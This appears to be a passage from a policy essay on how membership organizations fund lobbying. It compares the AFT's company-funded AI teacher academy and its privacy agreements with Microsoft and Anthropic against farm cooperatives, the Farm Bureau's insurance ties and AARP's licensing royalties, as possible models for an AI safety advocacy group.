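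Free training is also easy for rivals to match. Since July 2026 Anthropic has given verified schoolteachers free access to Claude for Teachers, a version of its AI system with a library of teaching skills, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions sign binding AI safety and privacy agreement with Anthropic* (2026). Teachers don't have to join a union to get it. The AFT can withstand this competition because most of its members presumably belong for other reasons, such as pay bargaining or legal protection. An AI safety organization that relied on training to attract members would find the competition much harder to withstand.

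### Weingarten's demands

Randi Weingarten, the AFT's president since 2008, has worked with the AI companies while campaigning against them. In Route Fifty's *Teachers union looks to states and industry for AI regulation* (2025), she said the union had gone directly to companies for basic rules because federal law provided none. That December she condemned President Trump's executive order against state AI laws as proof of his administration's loyalty to "Big Tech". In the same statement, the AFT cited Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI as companies that work with communities. In March 2026 she spoke at OpenAI's event *Building an AI-Ready Workforce*, and in April she joined Senator Bernie Sanders on Capitol Hill to warn about unregulated AI, as the AFT reported.

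The union's demands grew stricter after it accepted the AI companies' money. In May, Weingarten called for bans on screens before third grade, AI tools for elementary school students, and "companion" chatbots for anyone under 16. She also called for a tax on the big technology companies. Her plan asked the federal government to develop teacher training independent of AI developers (Sparks, 2026, *Teachers’ Union’s AI Plan Seeks ‘Big Tech Tax,’ Elementary Screen Bans*), even though those developers fund the union's own training. Delegates to the AFT's convention backed the plan in July and voted to campaign for a tax on AI developers.

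On September 15 Weingarten appeared at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, where Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, both called for stronger oversight of AI (Stan, 2026, *Hit the brakes*). Five days later, in her column *AI safety must be the priority* (2026), she urged officials to make safety as important as innovation.

She usually uses "safety" to mean the privacy and well-being of children, but the AFT has also joined PauseAI and ControlAI in endorsing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement about keeping humans in charge of AI. Endorsing a statement requires little of the union, so its donation to Guardrails Alliance, the political committee that opposed candidates in the midterms, is better evidence that it will spend something on AI policy outside schools.

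### What Microsoft and Anthropic signed

Microsoft signed an agreement with the National Academy for AI Instruction on September 7, 2026. Under the academy's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), the company may not train AI models on data from students or educators, except for narrow safety and security purposes. It may not sell the data or use it for advertising, and it must report data breaches within 72 hours. Its school products may not simulate friendship or make decisions for teachers or students without allowing for human review. Microsoft must also fund an independent study of how well its products work for different groups of students, and it has no say over who carries out the study or what they publish.

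A school district can enforce these terms once they are part of its own contract with Microsoft. It can then cancel the contract over a serious breach that the company fails to fix, or seek damages. The academy can also enforce the agreement, but it normally has to consult Microsoft first and give it a reasonable time to fix the problem. It can go straight to court to prevent serious harm. If Microsoft still doesn't comply, the academy or the AFT can publicly withdraw its recognition that the company meets the standard. Parents have a weaker position. Microsoft must give them plain-language guides to its products, for example, but only the academy can take action if it doesn't.

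Accounts differ on whether districts have to ask for the protections. *Microsoft's move in the AI school debate* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said they would take effect everywhere on November 1 even if a district did nothing. But the signed text requires Microsoft to provide them on request, and the company's fact sheet, *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, says districts "can add them" to their agreements. The difference could be large in practice because many districts will never ask.

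Anthropic's agreement took effect on November 10. *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (Modan, 2026) reports that its terms apply to the company's existing agreements with school districts, and the AFT says they apply automatically. But the text published by the National Academy for AI Instruction again refers to requests, so a district would be prudent to make one.

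The agreements also expire after two years unless both sides renew them, and Microsoft can leave with 60 days' notice. The bans on selling data and training on it would still apply afterward, and so should any terms that a district has already written into its own contract. Another weakness is that the agreements let Microsoft use data to improve its products once it has removed anything that identifies a student. *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026) cites research in which AI models re-identified people from supposedly anonymous data by cross-referencing background facts and writing style.

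The agreements do almost nothing outside schools. They cover only products that companies design and market mainly for education, and they exclude general-purpose tools even when schools use them. They don't require anyone to inspect a powerful model before release. The clause most relevant to people who worry about loss of control, that AI systems "must not act beyond their defined scope, permissions, or authorized limits", applies to a homework helper but not to the larger system it is built on. More encouragingly, the agreements are evidence that a membership organization can get large AI companies to sign binding terms.

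### Access or dependence

The funding may have helped the union get those terms. The academy gave Weingarten regular contact with the three companies, and Microsoft accepted enforceable rules 14 months after the launch. She says the companies have kept their promise not to influence the curriculum. Their $23 million did not stop the union from voting for a tax on AI developers.

But Microsoft may have signed for a reason unrelated to the academy. In May Weingarten complained that the companies were slow to accept the standards because they would have to change their products. Microsoft signed in the week after New York City announced a one-year moratorium on AI in its schools. The AFT says the negotiations had taken months, so the moratorium can't be the only reason. Still, a company that might lose the country's largest school district as a customer has a good reason to offer guarantees,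 whether or not it funds teacher training.

Grant size doesn't predict which companies signed, either. Anthropic gave the least and signed in November. OpenAI gave 20 times as much, was still negotiating in September, and apparently had not signed when Anthropic did.

More worryingly, the companies may have bought something too. Route Fifty's *National AI training hub for educators to open* (2025) reported that they would gain a "wealth of information" about adapting their products to the classroom. They can also show schools that they have the union's approval. Microsoft describes the terms as principles it has "long championed". If that is true, the union won less than it appears to have. The child-safety campaigner Josh Golin told Common Dreams that the Microsoft agreement puts an unfair burden on schools, and that Congress and the states should have passed rules that attorneys general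 and private citizens could enforce.

In MORE Caucus' *An Open Letter to AFT President Randi Weingarten* (2025), two UFT chapter leaders complained that the academy had launched with little input from members like them, though they shared its stated aim of making AI serve students. The prospect of jobs, like grants, can soften a union's position on AI. The building trades want the work of constructing data centers, which is one source of the divisions that Arria (2026) describes in *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI*.

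The AFT itself could easily do without the money. Over five years, $23 million comes to about $2.45 per member per year, which a small rise in dues would cover. The academy depends on the money much more. If Microsoft broke the agreement in 2028, the academy would have to discipline a company that provides more than half its budget, probably just as it began to look for its next grant. Districts could still enforce their own contracts, but they would have less warning of a problem if the academy kept quiet.

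The evidence so far suggests that the AFT has kept its independence, at least on schools. There is less evidence about its independence on the most dangerous AI systems. The funders lose little from declarations and columns, or from a demand for a tax that Congress is unlikely to pass soon.

### What would settle the question

The most informative test would be a bill that had a real chance of passing and that the three companies strongly opposed, such as a strict inspection law. The grants would look harmless if the AFT put money and lobbyists behind the bill, and much less so if it only signed a letter while similar unions that take no money from AI companies lobbied hard. One weak response wouldn't prove much, because the union might have other priorities that year. A pattern over several bills would be more convincing, especially if the AFT became quieter as the grants approached their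 end in 2030.

Drafts of the agreements would also help, by showing which demands the union dropped and whether the companies' other school customers already had the same terms. If a company that had never funded the academy, such as Google, signed the standard, that would suggest that the union didn't need the grants to get the agreements and could give up the funding without losing much influence.

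### When the government pays

Public money is another way to fund training, and perhaps a safer one. The British government set up the Union Learning Fund in 1998 to help unions provide courses at work in subjects like reading, mathematics and computing. Unions also trained learning representatives, who encouraged their colleagues to sign up. Non-members could often take the courses too, so the courses gave people less reason to join than a members-only benefit would have.

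By 2020 the fund was worth about £12 million a year in England. That October the government announced it would stop paying in March 2021, arguing that the money would reach more people through national training programs. Unions and some large employers objected, but the government went ahead. The learning representatives kept their legal right to paid time off for their duties, but lost most of the money for the courses they had been recruiting people to take. Scotland and Wales continued to fund union learning separately.

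The government's argument had some basis, since most workers don't belong to a union. But a government can make the same argument against almost any benefit it funds through a membership organization. As with Sweden's unemployment funds, the unions had built part of their appeal on money that politicians could take away.

### Who should pay for training

Chalkbeat's *National AI training hub for educators to open* (2025) reports that the AFT's academy is partly modeled on the training centers of the United Brotherhood of Carpenters. Its funding is different. Much of the money for the Carpenters' centers comes from employers, who contribute under contracts negotiated with the union. An employer who wants to stop paying has to win that change in bargaining with a union that can strike, whereas Microsoft can decline to renew a grant to the academy.

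An AI safety organization would have no employers to bargain with, so it would probably have to fund training through either dues or grants. Suppose it has 100,000 members and a fifth of them take a course each year. At the academy's target of $57.50 per person, the training would cost $1.15 million a year, or $11.50 per member. If a grant from an AI company covered this, the organization could spend the same amount of its dues on lobbying, and the company would in effect be funding lobbying against itself.

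A company might accept this for a while, because some of its leaders want regulation or because the grant makes it look responsible. It would have less reason to do so once the lobbying threatened to delay a product worth billions. If members had joined mainly for the training, the organization would then have to choose between its members and its policy, and its staff might start avoiding that choice long before the company mentioned it. The organization would be safer paying for the basic courses out of dues. It could still use company money for extras that few members would leave over, such as free access to AI tools.

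## Trade and insurance: farm cooperatives and the Farm Bureau

American farmers found that they could raise political money by doing business together, not just through plain dues or grants. A cooperative is a company owned by its customers or suppliers, so it can earn money from trade that its members would do anyway. Three national farm organizations both built cooperatives and lobbied. The Grange lost most of its members within five years and the Farmers' Alliance collapsed almost completely, but the Farm Bureau has lasted a century.

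### How a cooperative makes money

Suppose a cooperative buys 10,000 tons of fertilizer at $540 a ton, when a farmer buying alone would pay $600. Storage and staff cost another $30 a ton. If it charges its members the usual $600, it has $300,000 left at the end of the year. The cooperative divides this surplus among its members in proportion to how much each bought, whereas an ordinary company would pay it to shareholders in proportion to their shares. A member who bought 20 tons gets $600 back, which is called a patronage refund. If the members agree to set aside a tenth of the surplus for lobbying, they raise $30,000, and the refund on 20 tons falls to $540.

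The practice of charging the market price and refunding the surplus later comes from a shop that weavers and other workers opened in Rochdale, England, in 1844. Charging $570 from the start would be more popular, but it would leave the cooperative with no reserve if its costs rose, and it would probably start a price war with local dealers.

Joint selling can help farmers wait for a better price. Farmers in one area harvest at about the same time, which pushes the price down. If wheat sells for $4.00 a bushel in the fall and $4.60 in the spring, and storage costs 30 cents, a cooperative that can wait gains its members 30 cents a bushel, though prices don't always rise. Farmers have debts to pay in the fall, so the cooperative needs credit to pay them something while the wheat is in storage. A bank may lend to a group on better terms than to one farmer if the members guarantee one another's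 debts. But a drought hits all of them at once, so they may be unable to cover one another's debts when the bank needs them to.

Only members get the refund, but some of the other gains reach free riders. If the cooperative forces a local dealer to cut fertilizer prices, farmers who never joined pay less too.

### The Grange

Oliver Kelley, a clerk at the Department of Agriculture, founded the Grange with several colleagues in 1867 as a secret society for farm families, with rituals, picnics and full membership for women. It grew fast in the early 1870s, when farmers blamed railroads and middlemen for their low incomes and the Grange offered to help them buy directly from manufacturers. Membership then fell from about 860,000 in 1875 to about 124,000 in 1880, the same drop as if 68% of members had renewed each year and nobody new had joined.

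State Granges appointed agents who pooled orders for plows and sewing machines, and some Granges went into manufacturing. The Iowa Grange made its own harvesters, which were cheap but left it badly in debt. Many Grange stores gave too much credit, or cut prices so far that they had no reserves when a dealer undercut them. By 1876 the National Grange was recommending the Rochdale rules, but many of the businesses were already failing.

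They also faced a strong competitor in Montgomery Ward, a mail-order firm that started in Chicago in 1872 and advertised itself as the original Grange supply house. It sold to farmers at low prices and didn't ask them to run a store or guarantee a neighbor's debts. The Grange had shown that there was a market for cheap goods by mail, but a firm that didn't have to fund political work was better at supplying them.

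Failed businesses were probably only one reason people left. Local Granges had formed in a hurry, and some members had joined mainly to fight the railroads. In the early 1870s Illinois, Iowa, Minnesota and Wisconsin passed laws to control what railroads charged. These became known as the Granger laws, though merchants had wanted them too. The record of winning and defending these policies was mixed. Wisconsin repealed most of its law in 1876 and Iowa followed in 1878, while the Grange was shrinking. But in 1877 the Supreme Court upheld an Illinois law on grain warehouse charges, establishing that states could regulate such businesses.

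The Grange itself survived and later regained much of its membership, and its strongest branches were in the Northeast. It relied more on social life and mutual insurance than on making harvesters.

### The Farmers' Alliance

The Farmers' Alliance, which began in Texas in the 1870s, took on farmers' dependence on merchant credit, a harder problem than the price of plows. Many cotton farmers bought supplies on credit from a local merchant, who took a claim on the coming crop as security. He charged higher prices for goods bought on credit, and the difference could amount to interest of more than 50% a year. A farmer who still owed money after the harvest had to go back to the same merchant the next spring.

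In 1887 the Texas Alliance opened a statewide exchange in Dallas under Charles Macune. It sold members' cotton in bulk and bought their supplies. For members who had no cash, Macune devised a joint note. Farmers in a county listed the supplies they needed and jointly promised to pay for them after the harvest, and those who owned land put it up as security for those who didn't. The exchange planned to borrow from banks against these notes.

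Most of the banks refused. The exchange had already ordered goods, and it had raised far less than the $2 it had asked of each member. In June 1888 farmers gathered at courthouses across Texas to save it. Their contributions kept it open for some months, but it closed in 1889. Macune blamed hostile bankers and merchants, but a banker might have refused out of caution, because the exchange had very little capital and its borrowers all depended on one crop.

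That December Macune proposed that the federal government do the lending. Under his subtreasury plan, a farmer would store cotton in a government warehouse and borrow up to 80% of its value at 1% interest, with a year to sell it. On cotton worth $500, she could borrow $400 and pay $4 in interest. Neither major party adopted the plan, and many Alliance members moved to the new People's Party, whose supporters were called Populists. Its presidential candidate won more than a million votes in 1892, about 8.5% of the total.

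Historians disagree about how the exchange affected its members. Lawrence Goodwyn, in *Democratic Promise* (1976), argued that farmers learned politics through the cooperatives. In his account, they joined to escape the merchant, found that the banks backed him, and concluded that they had to change the monetary system. Charles Postel, in *The Populist Vision* (2007), described Populists who already had large ambitions. They admired big organizations and modern business methods, and wanted farmers to have the same advantages of scale as the railroads. On that view, the subtreasury extended the exchange's business plan, so the exchange's failure need not have radicalized anyone.

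Both accounts could be partly true. If Goodwyn is right, a benefit can turn customers into activists, provided they run into the same obstacle the organization wants to remove by law. If Postel is closer, the exchange mostly attracted people who were already open to such a law. The timing fits Goodwyn's account, since the plan followed the exchange's failure within months. But the plan was Macune's, so its timing is weaker evidence of how ordinary members reached their opinions. Other historians have doubted that the cooperatives were widespread enough to have the effect Goodwyn described.

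The Alliance had more than a million members in 1890 but had all but disappeared by the middle of the decade, as its businesses failed and its members quarreled over whether to leave the Democrats. The Populists backed the Democratic candidate in 1896 and then faded too. Congress never passed the subtreasury plan, though in 1933 the government began lending farmers money against stored crops in much the same way. That delay is discouraging for people who want a law within a few years.

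### The Farm Bureau

The Farm Bureau started with a benefit that taxpayers helped to fund. From 1914 the federal government shared the cost of county agents, who taught farmers better methods. Many states required a local association of farmers, known as a farm bureau, to sponsor the agent, and its members often got the agent's help first. In 1919 state groups formed a national body, the American Farm Bureau Federation (AFBF).

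Public money got the organization started quickly, but membership fell by about two-thirds between 1921 and 1933. Farm incomes dropped sharply after 1920, and non-members could get the agents' advice too, since agents were supposed to help every farmer. The table gives approximate figures. The Farm Bureau counts families rather than individuals.

| Year | Farm Bureau member families | US farms |
|---|---|---|
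| 1921 | 466,000 | 6.5 million |
| 1933 | 163,000 | 6.7 million |
| 1950 | 1.4 million | 5.4 million |
| 1980 | more than 3 million | 2.4 million |
| Early 2020s | nearly 6 million | 1.9 million |

Part of the recovery after 1933 came from the New Deal, because county agents helped to run the new farm subsidies, which gave farmers a reason to stay close to the agents. The other part came from companies that state farm bureaus set up to sell fuel, feed and insurance. In Illinois, where this was particularly effective, the farm bureau controlled the companies and reserved their patronage refunds for its own members, so a farmer who wanted the refund had to pay dues to the lobby. Olson used this arrangement as one of his main examples of by-product theory. Hansen found that farmers also joined in response to political threats, which is a reason not to credit insurance with all of the growth.

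The businesses made the Farm Bureau less dependent on the government. In 1954 the agriculture secretary barred county agents from working for farm organizations. This ended what remained of the original benefit, but membership kept growing.

The Farm Bureau has also helped pass more laws than either predecessor. In the early 1920s it worked with a group of farm-state legislators to pass the Capper-Volstead Act, which lets farmers sell jointly without breaking antitrust law. It backed the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, which began modern crop subsidies, and the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025, which increased support for crops and cut food assistance for poor households. *Critics fear Farm Bureau-backed One Big Beautiful Bill broke a coalition* (Hand, 2026) reports concern that the 2025 law will lose farmers political support. Since the 1970s, Congress has usually handled farm subsidies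 and food assistance in one bill, which gave city representatives a reason to vote for it. Farmers need those votes because only 1.9 million farms are left.

### How insurance customers became members

By the early 2020s the Farm Bureau had about three times as many member families as there were farms in the country. Even if one family from every farm belonged, two-thirds of the member families would have no farm. This slightly overstates how many lack ties to farming, since some farms support several families and some members are landowners or retired farmers.

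Insurance explains most of the difference. In the 1920s farmers had fewer car accidents than city drivers, but insurers often charged them similar prices. A company that insured only farmers could charge less and still make money. Over time these companies grew by selling to other people. The Illinois Farm Bureau founded Country Financial in 1925 to get farmers better insurance prices. WMOI's *Illinois Farm Bureau Affiliation to End on December 20* (2024) reports that people who had never farmed could insure a house or car with Country, but first had to join the Illinois Farm Bureau.

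This arrangement worked well for the lobby as long as Country was cheap enough that people didn't mind the dues. But the original price advantage disappeared once every insurer could charge by location and driving record, and the dues became a small extra cost on an ordinary product. Ohio's Farm Bureau insurer had gone after a wider market much earlier, and in 1955 it changed its name to Nationwide.

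Some state farm bureaus offer benefits that are harder to copy. Indiana lets its Farm Bureau sell members health coverage that is exempt from the rules for ordinary insurance, so it can turn down people with expensive illnesses. AgriNews' *Farm Bureau news* reports that the Indiana Farm Bureau has enrolled over 14,400 people in more than 9,100 plans. Competitors can't match the price without the same exemption, though the legislature could remove it.

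### Illinois ends the requirement

In September 2024 Country told customers that from January it would require membership only for farm-related policies. WGLT's *Illinois Farm Bureau challenging expulsion from national federation* (2024) is the source for the figures below. The Illinois Farm Bureau had about 400,000 members, of whom just over 70,000 were farmers, farmland owners or people working in agriculture. Dues were about $20 a year, and $5 of that went to the AFBF. Country had about 250,000 non-farm policies in the state. If all those customers dropped their membership, the AFBF would lose $1.25 million a year and the Illinois organization $3.75 million.

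Country operates in 19 states, and Illinois was the only one where it made non-farm customers join the Farm Bureau. It said these customers had complained for a decade or more, and that some had their policies canceled because they overlooked the membership. Online sales made the problem worse. An agent could explain to a dentist in Chicago why she had to join a farmers' group, but if she was buying online, the requirement was one more reason to abandon the form. According to AgriNews (2024), Brian Duncan, then the Illinois Farm Bureau's president, said the company had to modernize to stay competitive.

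The AFBF's board voted in November to expel the Illinois Farm Bureau. AFBF president Zippy Duvall warned that the Farm Bureau would lose hundreds of thousands of members because of the change. The AFBF also objected that an insurance company had made the decision instead of farmers, although the same people sat on the boards of Country and the Illinois Farm Bureau. Illinois sued to stop the expulsion, citing a 1990 agreement in which the AFBF had promised not to end its membership over its affiliates' business activities.

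Illinois Farm Bureau (2024) answered that the AFBF drew much of its "stature and perceived power" from insurance customers who were not farmers, even though the Illinois bureau had counted those same customers among its own members for decades. It also says that the AFBF repeatedly turned down offers of money to soften the loss. If so, the AFBF wanted more than its $5 per member. Expulsion makes more sense as a warning to other states than as a way to recover dues, because the AFBF would also lose the remaining Illinois members' dues. At $5 each, nearly 6 million families would bring in almost $30 million a year, and most of that could be at risk if every affiliated insurer followed Country.

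The requirement had kept many people in the Farm Bureau. Miller (2026), in *Huge turmoil at the Illinois Farm Bureau, Country Financial*, puts the loss at 169,000 members, or about 42% of the total, in roughly a year. Swedish unions lost only about 8% of their members after the 2007 fee increase. Not all of the 169,000 decided to leave, however. One customer who commented on Miller's post recalled that the dues stopped appearing on the bill. People might have stayed for years if they'd had to cancel to leave, but few people who don't farm seek out a form to join a farm bureau.

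Other comments suggest what these members thought they were buying. One never saw the value of belonging and suspected that the dues went to lobbying unrelated to insurance. Another found the dues annoying but not excessive, and refused to pay into the political fund. A third said that discounted amusement park tickets more than covered the dues. These few comments are not a survey, but none of the commenters said they missed having a voice in farm policy.

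The 169,000 had contributed about $845,000 a year to the AFBF, at $5 each. By December 2025 the Illinois Farm Bureau alone had spent more than $4 million on lawyers, nearly five times that annual amount.

### A dispute without an ending

Duncan lost the presidency because of the fight. In December 2025, delegates gave nearly 57% of the vote to Philip Nelson, a former president who promised to repair relations with the AFBF, according to WGLT's *Illinois Farm Bureau delegates reject president's bid for 2nd term* (2025). The AFBF had suspended the expulsion while the lawsuit continued.

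Directors who lose a Farm Bureau election normally resign from the insurer's board too. WGLT's *Former Illinois Farm Bureau president refuses to resign seat* (2026) reports that Duncan and four others refused. The Farm Bureau's board elects the insurer's directors by voting on behalf of policyholders in all 19 states, but once elected, those directors have to act for the policyholders. A director who kept the membership requirement to please the Farm Bureau, knowing that it drove away customers, would be in a difficult position.

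The dispute continued after Nelson's election. In September 2026 Country's main company, Country Mutual, sued the AFBF. *Alleging 'unlawful conspiracy,' Country Financial sues American Farm Bureau Federation* (Hand, 2026) reports that Country Mutual accuses the federation of anticompetitive conduct and breach of contract, among other things. In November, nine former directors wrote to the current board. According to *9 former Illinois Farm Bureau board members call for change* (Hand, 2026), they alleged that at least one current director had acted against the organizations' interests and should abstain from discussing the suit. The dispute was still unresolved later that month, two years after the vote to expel Illinois.

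A mutual insurer belongs to its policyholders, much as a cooperative belongs to its members. In a separate lawsuit, some of Country Mutual's policyholders argue that it should provide insurance at cost and return the money it doesn't need. Hilton reports in *SCOTUS declines to hear lawsuit over Country Mutual Insurance profits* that the "excess surplus" is more than $3.5 billion, according to court documents. The case is partly about how much an insurer should hold in reserve for bad years, but the sum is about 700 times what the 250,000 non-farm policies brought in each year in Farm Bureau dues. Country could easily have replaced those dues, and it did offer to make up part of the loss.

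### Without a common market

In 1887 the cotton farmers of a Texas county bought the same supplies, sold the same crop and owed money to the same few merchants. People at risk from AI have much less trade in common. A bookkeeper, a truck driver and the parent of a teenager who uses a chatbot don't buy the same things for work, and an AI system that escaped human control would endanger all of them whatever they buy.

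Freelancers such as translators and illustrators come closest to the farmers' position. Suppose 20,000 of them each spend $600 a year on software, and a joint contract gets them 15% off. They would save $1.8 million a year, and setting aside a third of that for politics would raise $600,000. But a software company can give the same discount to anyone at almost no cost, so a competitor could match it more easily than a dealer could match cheap fertilizer. The software company might also be one the organization wants regulated.

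Joint selling could be worth more to them, since they often depend on a few online platforms for work. It is also legally risky. The Capper-Volstead Act protects farmers, but self-employed translators who agree on a minimum price may be guilty of price-fixing. An organization could campaign for a similar exemption, and its members would have a direct interest in winning it. If Goodwyn was right about Texas, members might also learn a good deal from the campaign about the companies on the other side, though they would learn more about rates of pay than about inspecting powerful models.

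Car and home insurance don't require a common market, which is why the Farm Bureau could sell them to people in Chicago. An AI safety organization could do the same through an existing insurer. It would lack the Farm Bureau's early advantage, because people who worry about AI are not known to have fewer car accidents. It would also lack the 70,000 people in agriculture who gave the Illinois Farm Bureau a reason to exist after the customers left. Nearly all of its members would be like Country's non-farm customers. About two-thirds of those customers left within a year or so of the rule change, assuming each of the 250,000 policies represented one member. At that rate, an organization with 100,000 such members would keep about 32,000.

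## Licensing income: how AARP pays for its lobbying

AARP, the American organization for people aged 50 and over, also relies on insurance customers who may not care about its politics. It charges other companies royalties for using its name on their products, rather than owning an insurer itself. In 2023 those royalties brought in nearly four times as much as members' dues.

### Insurance for retired teachers

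Ethel Percy Andrus, a retired school principal, founded the National Retired Teachers Association in California in 1947. Many of its members had no health insurance, because insurers thought old people were a bad risk and Medicare, the federal health program for people over 65, did not exist until 1965. Most insurers she asked to cover them turned her down. In the mid-1950s she found Leonard Davis, an insurance broker in New York State, who persuaded a company to cover the members as a group. The wider work for retired Americans came later, as Ballotpedia notes, and Andrus started AARP in 1958 so that people who had never taught could join too.

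Davis helped pay for AARP's launch, and in 1963 he founded Colonial Penn, which became the only company allowed to sell insurance to AARP's members and made him very rich. His associates had great influence inside AARP, and critics came to see the organization as Colonial Penn's sales department. In the late 1970s, *Consumer Reports* and *60 Minutes* exposed the arrangement and the poor value of some of the policies. AARP then invited other insurers to bid, and Prudential replaced Colonial Penn in the early 1980s. UnitedHealthcare took over in the late 1990s.

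The scandal did not stop AARP's growth. Its membership rose from 13 million in 1979 to roughly 33 million by the early 1990s, partly because it lowered its minimum age from 55 to 50. AARP could drop its insurer without losing members because they knew AARP's name, not the insurer's. This was nearly the reverse of the situation in Illinois, where Country could drop the Farm Bureau and keep its customers.

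### Royalties and dues

Most of the insurance money passes through a trust that AARP controls. A member pays her premium to the trust, which deducts AARP's royalty and sends the rest to the insurer. AARP's *Consolidated Financial Statements and Report of Independent Certified Public Accountants* shows that the trust handled $12.1 billion in premiums in 2023 and supplied 63% of AARP's royalties. AARP received about 5.9 cents of each premium dollar. It also made $107 million by investing money held temporarily in the trust, after losing $73 million that way in 2022.

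The insurer pays the claims, so a year of high medical costs would not bankrupt AARP. A job-loss fund that insured its own members would have to pay claims itself, and a year of high claims could bankrupt it.

The 2023 accounts are the best guide to AARP's normal income because one very large payment distorts the 2024 figures. The last column assumes 38 million members, slightly more than AARP reports.

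| Operating revenue, 2023 | $ million | Per member |
|---|---|---|
| Royalties: health products | 905.7 | $23.83 |
| Royalties: financial products | 201.2 | $5.29 |
| Royalties: travel, shopping and other lifestyle products | 27.4 | $0.72 |
| Membership dues | 289.2 | $7.61 |
| Advertising | 140.9 | $3.71 |
| Contributions | 111.2 | $2.93 |
| Grants | 110.0 | $2.89 |
| Consulting, driving courses and other | 68.2 | $1.79 |

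AARP earns $29.85 in royalties per member. It earns very little from the discounts that many people associate with it, although these may persuade someone to join at 50, long before she needs insurance to fill the gaps in Medicare.

The figure of 38 million members is open to question. Paddock Post's *Executive Compensation at AARP 2024* (2026) divides the dues on AARP's 2024 tax return by $15 and gets about 25 million. That is probably too low, because AARP charges less per year for longer memberships and lets each member add another person in the household for free. But the free memberships also mean that some of the 38 million never decided to join.

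### What dues alone would pay for

AARP spent $278 million on recruiting and keeping members in 2023, which used up 96% of the dues. The remaining $11 million comes to 29 cents per member.

Even that small sum would cover most of AARP's federal lobbying in a typical year. Legis1's *AARP Ramps Up Lobbying to $6.6M in Q1 2025* puts the historical average at $3.75 million a quarter, or $15 million a year. AARP spent an unusually high $6.6 million in the first quarter of 2025, but four such quarters would cost only 70 cents per member.

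These figures leave out most of what makes AARP hard to ignore. It has offices in every state, and its volunteers and staff scheduled roughly 400 meetings with lawmakers for its 2025 Lobby Day, according to AARP (2025). Its accounts list $495 million for community engagement and outreach, which includes advocacy and other work. Publications and communications cost another $446 million. Advertising revenue covered less than a third of that, and dues would not have covered the rest.

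Without royalties, AARP would therefore have to charge about $37 per member instead of $7.61, or do far less. It could save money by recruiting less, since it recruits members partly because they may buy insurance. A smaller organization living on dues could still employ good lobbyists, but it would have trouble sending a magazine to millions of homes whenever Congress considered cutting Medicare.

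The number of members matters as much to a lobbying budget as royalties do. At AARP's average of 39 cents per member, an organization with 100,000 members would have $39,000 a year for federal lobbying, which would not pay for one experienced lobbyist.

### The $9 billion advance

In 2024 UnitedHealthcare paid AARP just over $9 billion to extend their agreement by 12 years. Axios' *UnitedHealth paid AARP $9B to sell Medicare products* (2025) reports that this fixed sum replaced the monthly royalties. Siviq, which republishes nonprofits' tax returns, lists AARP's revenue that year as $10.97 billion and its expenses as $1.77 billion. AARP's audited accounts, by contrast, still classed $8.72 billion of the payment as deferred revenue at the end of 2024, meaning AARP had the money but had not yet provided the years of licensing it was for.

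If AARP invested $9 billion at 4% and spent it evenly over 12 years, it would have about $960 million a year, a little more than all its health royalties in 2023.

The advance should make AARP more independent for a while. UnitedHealthcare could previously have threatened to stop monthly payments, but now it would have to try to recover money it has already paid. AARP will presumably want another contract, though, so it has more reason to avoid offending the company near the end of the 12 years than at the beginning.

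### Four fights in Congress

In 1988 AARP's leaders helped pass the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act. It limited what Medicare patients had to pay for hospital and doctors' bills, and it would have phased in coverage of prescription drugs. Older people had to pay for it all themselves. About 40% of them owed an extra premium that rose with income, up to $800 a person in 1989. Many already had similar coverage from a former employer, so they would be paying more for little or no added coverage.

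AARP had helped pass the law but could not make its own members accept it. Members wrote furious letters to AARP and to Congress. In August 1989, angry older people in Chicago blocked the car of Dan Rostenkowski, the chairman of the House committee that had written much of the law. AARP wanted to amend the act, but Congress repealed most of it that year, with the House voting 360 to 66. Some members resigned, though too few to interrupt AARP's growth.

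In 2003, Congress debated a Republican bill to add a drug benefit to Medicare through private insurers. Most Democrats opposed it as too generous to insurers and drug companies. AARP's chief executive, William Novelli, endorsed the bill days before the vote and backed it with a $7 million advertising campaign. The House passed it by 220 to 215, after Republican leaders held the vote open for almost three hours. With a margin that small, AARP's support may well have decided the result.

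Many older people disliked the new law, and tens of thousands of members resigned. AARP had about 35 million members, so even 100,000 resignations would have been less than 0.3% of the total. The drug benefit began in 2006 and became popular, and no later Congress has seriously tried to remove it. This is probably AARP's clearest success in winning and defending a policy.

In 2005 AARP and most of its members opposed President George W. Bush's plan to let younger workers put part of their Social Security taxes into private investment accounts. AARP paid for national advertising against the plan and encouraged members to contact Congress. There was no wave of resignations like the one in 2003. Support for the plan fell as Bush toured the country promoting it, and neither chamber voted on it. AARP can't take all the credit, because unions and nearly all Democrats in Congress also opposed the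 plan, and some Republicans were nervous about it from the start.

The 2010 health law divided the membership again. AARP's leaders wanted affordable insurance for people in their fifties and early sixties, and lower drug costs for people on Medicare. Many members feared the law's large savings in Medicare spending, and polls found older people more hostile to it than younger ones. AARP said in August 2009 that about 60,000 members had left over the issue since July 1, but that some 400,000 had joined in the same weeks. Its leaders endorsed the bill that November, and it became law the following March. In 2017 AARP helped defend the law against repeal.

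AARP also said in 2009 that it normally lost about 300,000 members a month. On a membership of 40 million, that implies a renewal rate of about 91%, counting deaths as non-renewals. The 60,000 who left in protest were few compared with those who were leaving anyway. By-product theory predicts this, and it makes resignations a poor measure of whether members agree with their leaders. For example, hardly any members left over the 1988 act, even though their anger helped get it repealed.

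### Did AARP build its constituency?

In the revolt of 1989, older people organized against a law that AARP supported, so their political energy can't have come entirely from AARP. This is a problem for anyone who wants to copy AARP.

The political scientist Andrea Campbell argued in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that much of older Americans' political activity came from Social Security. In the 1950s they were not an especially active group. As Social Security grew, it gave them more money and made it possible to retire, which left them with more time. It also gave them a monthly payment that politicians could cut. Their participation rose compared with that of younger people, and they responded strongly when their benefits were threatened, as in the early 1980s. Politicians and interest groups then had more reason to court them.

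Campbell's best evidence is that poorer retirees, who depended more on their Social Security benefits, were more active on the issue than richer ones, for example in writing to officials. Usually, richer people take more part in politics. If AARP's mailings had produced the activity, there would be no obvious reason for it to be concentrated among the people with the most to lose.

The dates are also consistent with the view that AARP drew on a constituency that government programs had already created. Social Security became law in 1935, 23 years before AARP began. AARP played little part in winning Medicare, since the National Council of Senior Citizens, a rival backed by unions, led that campaign.

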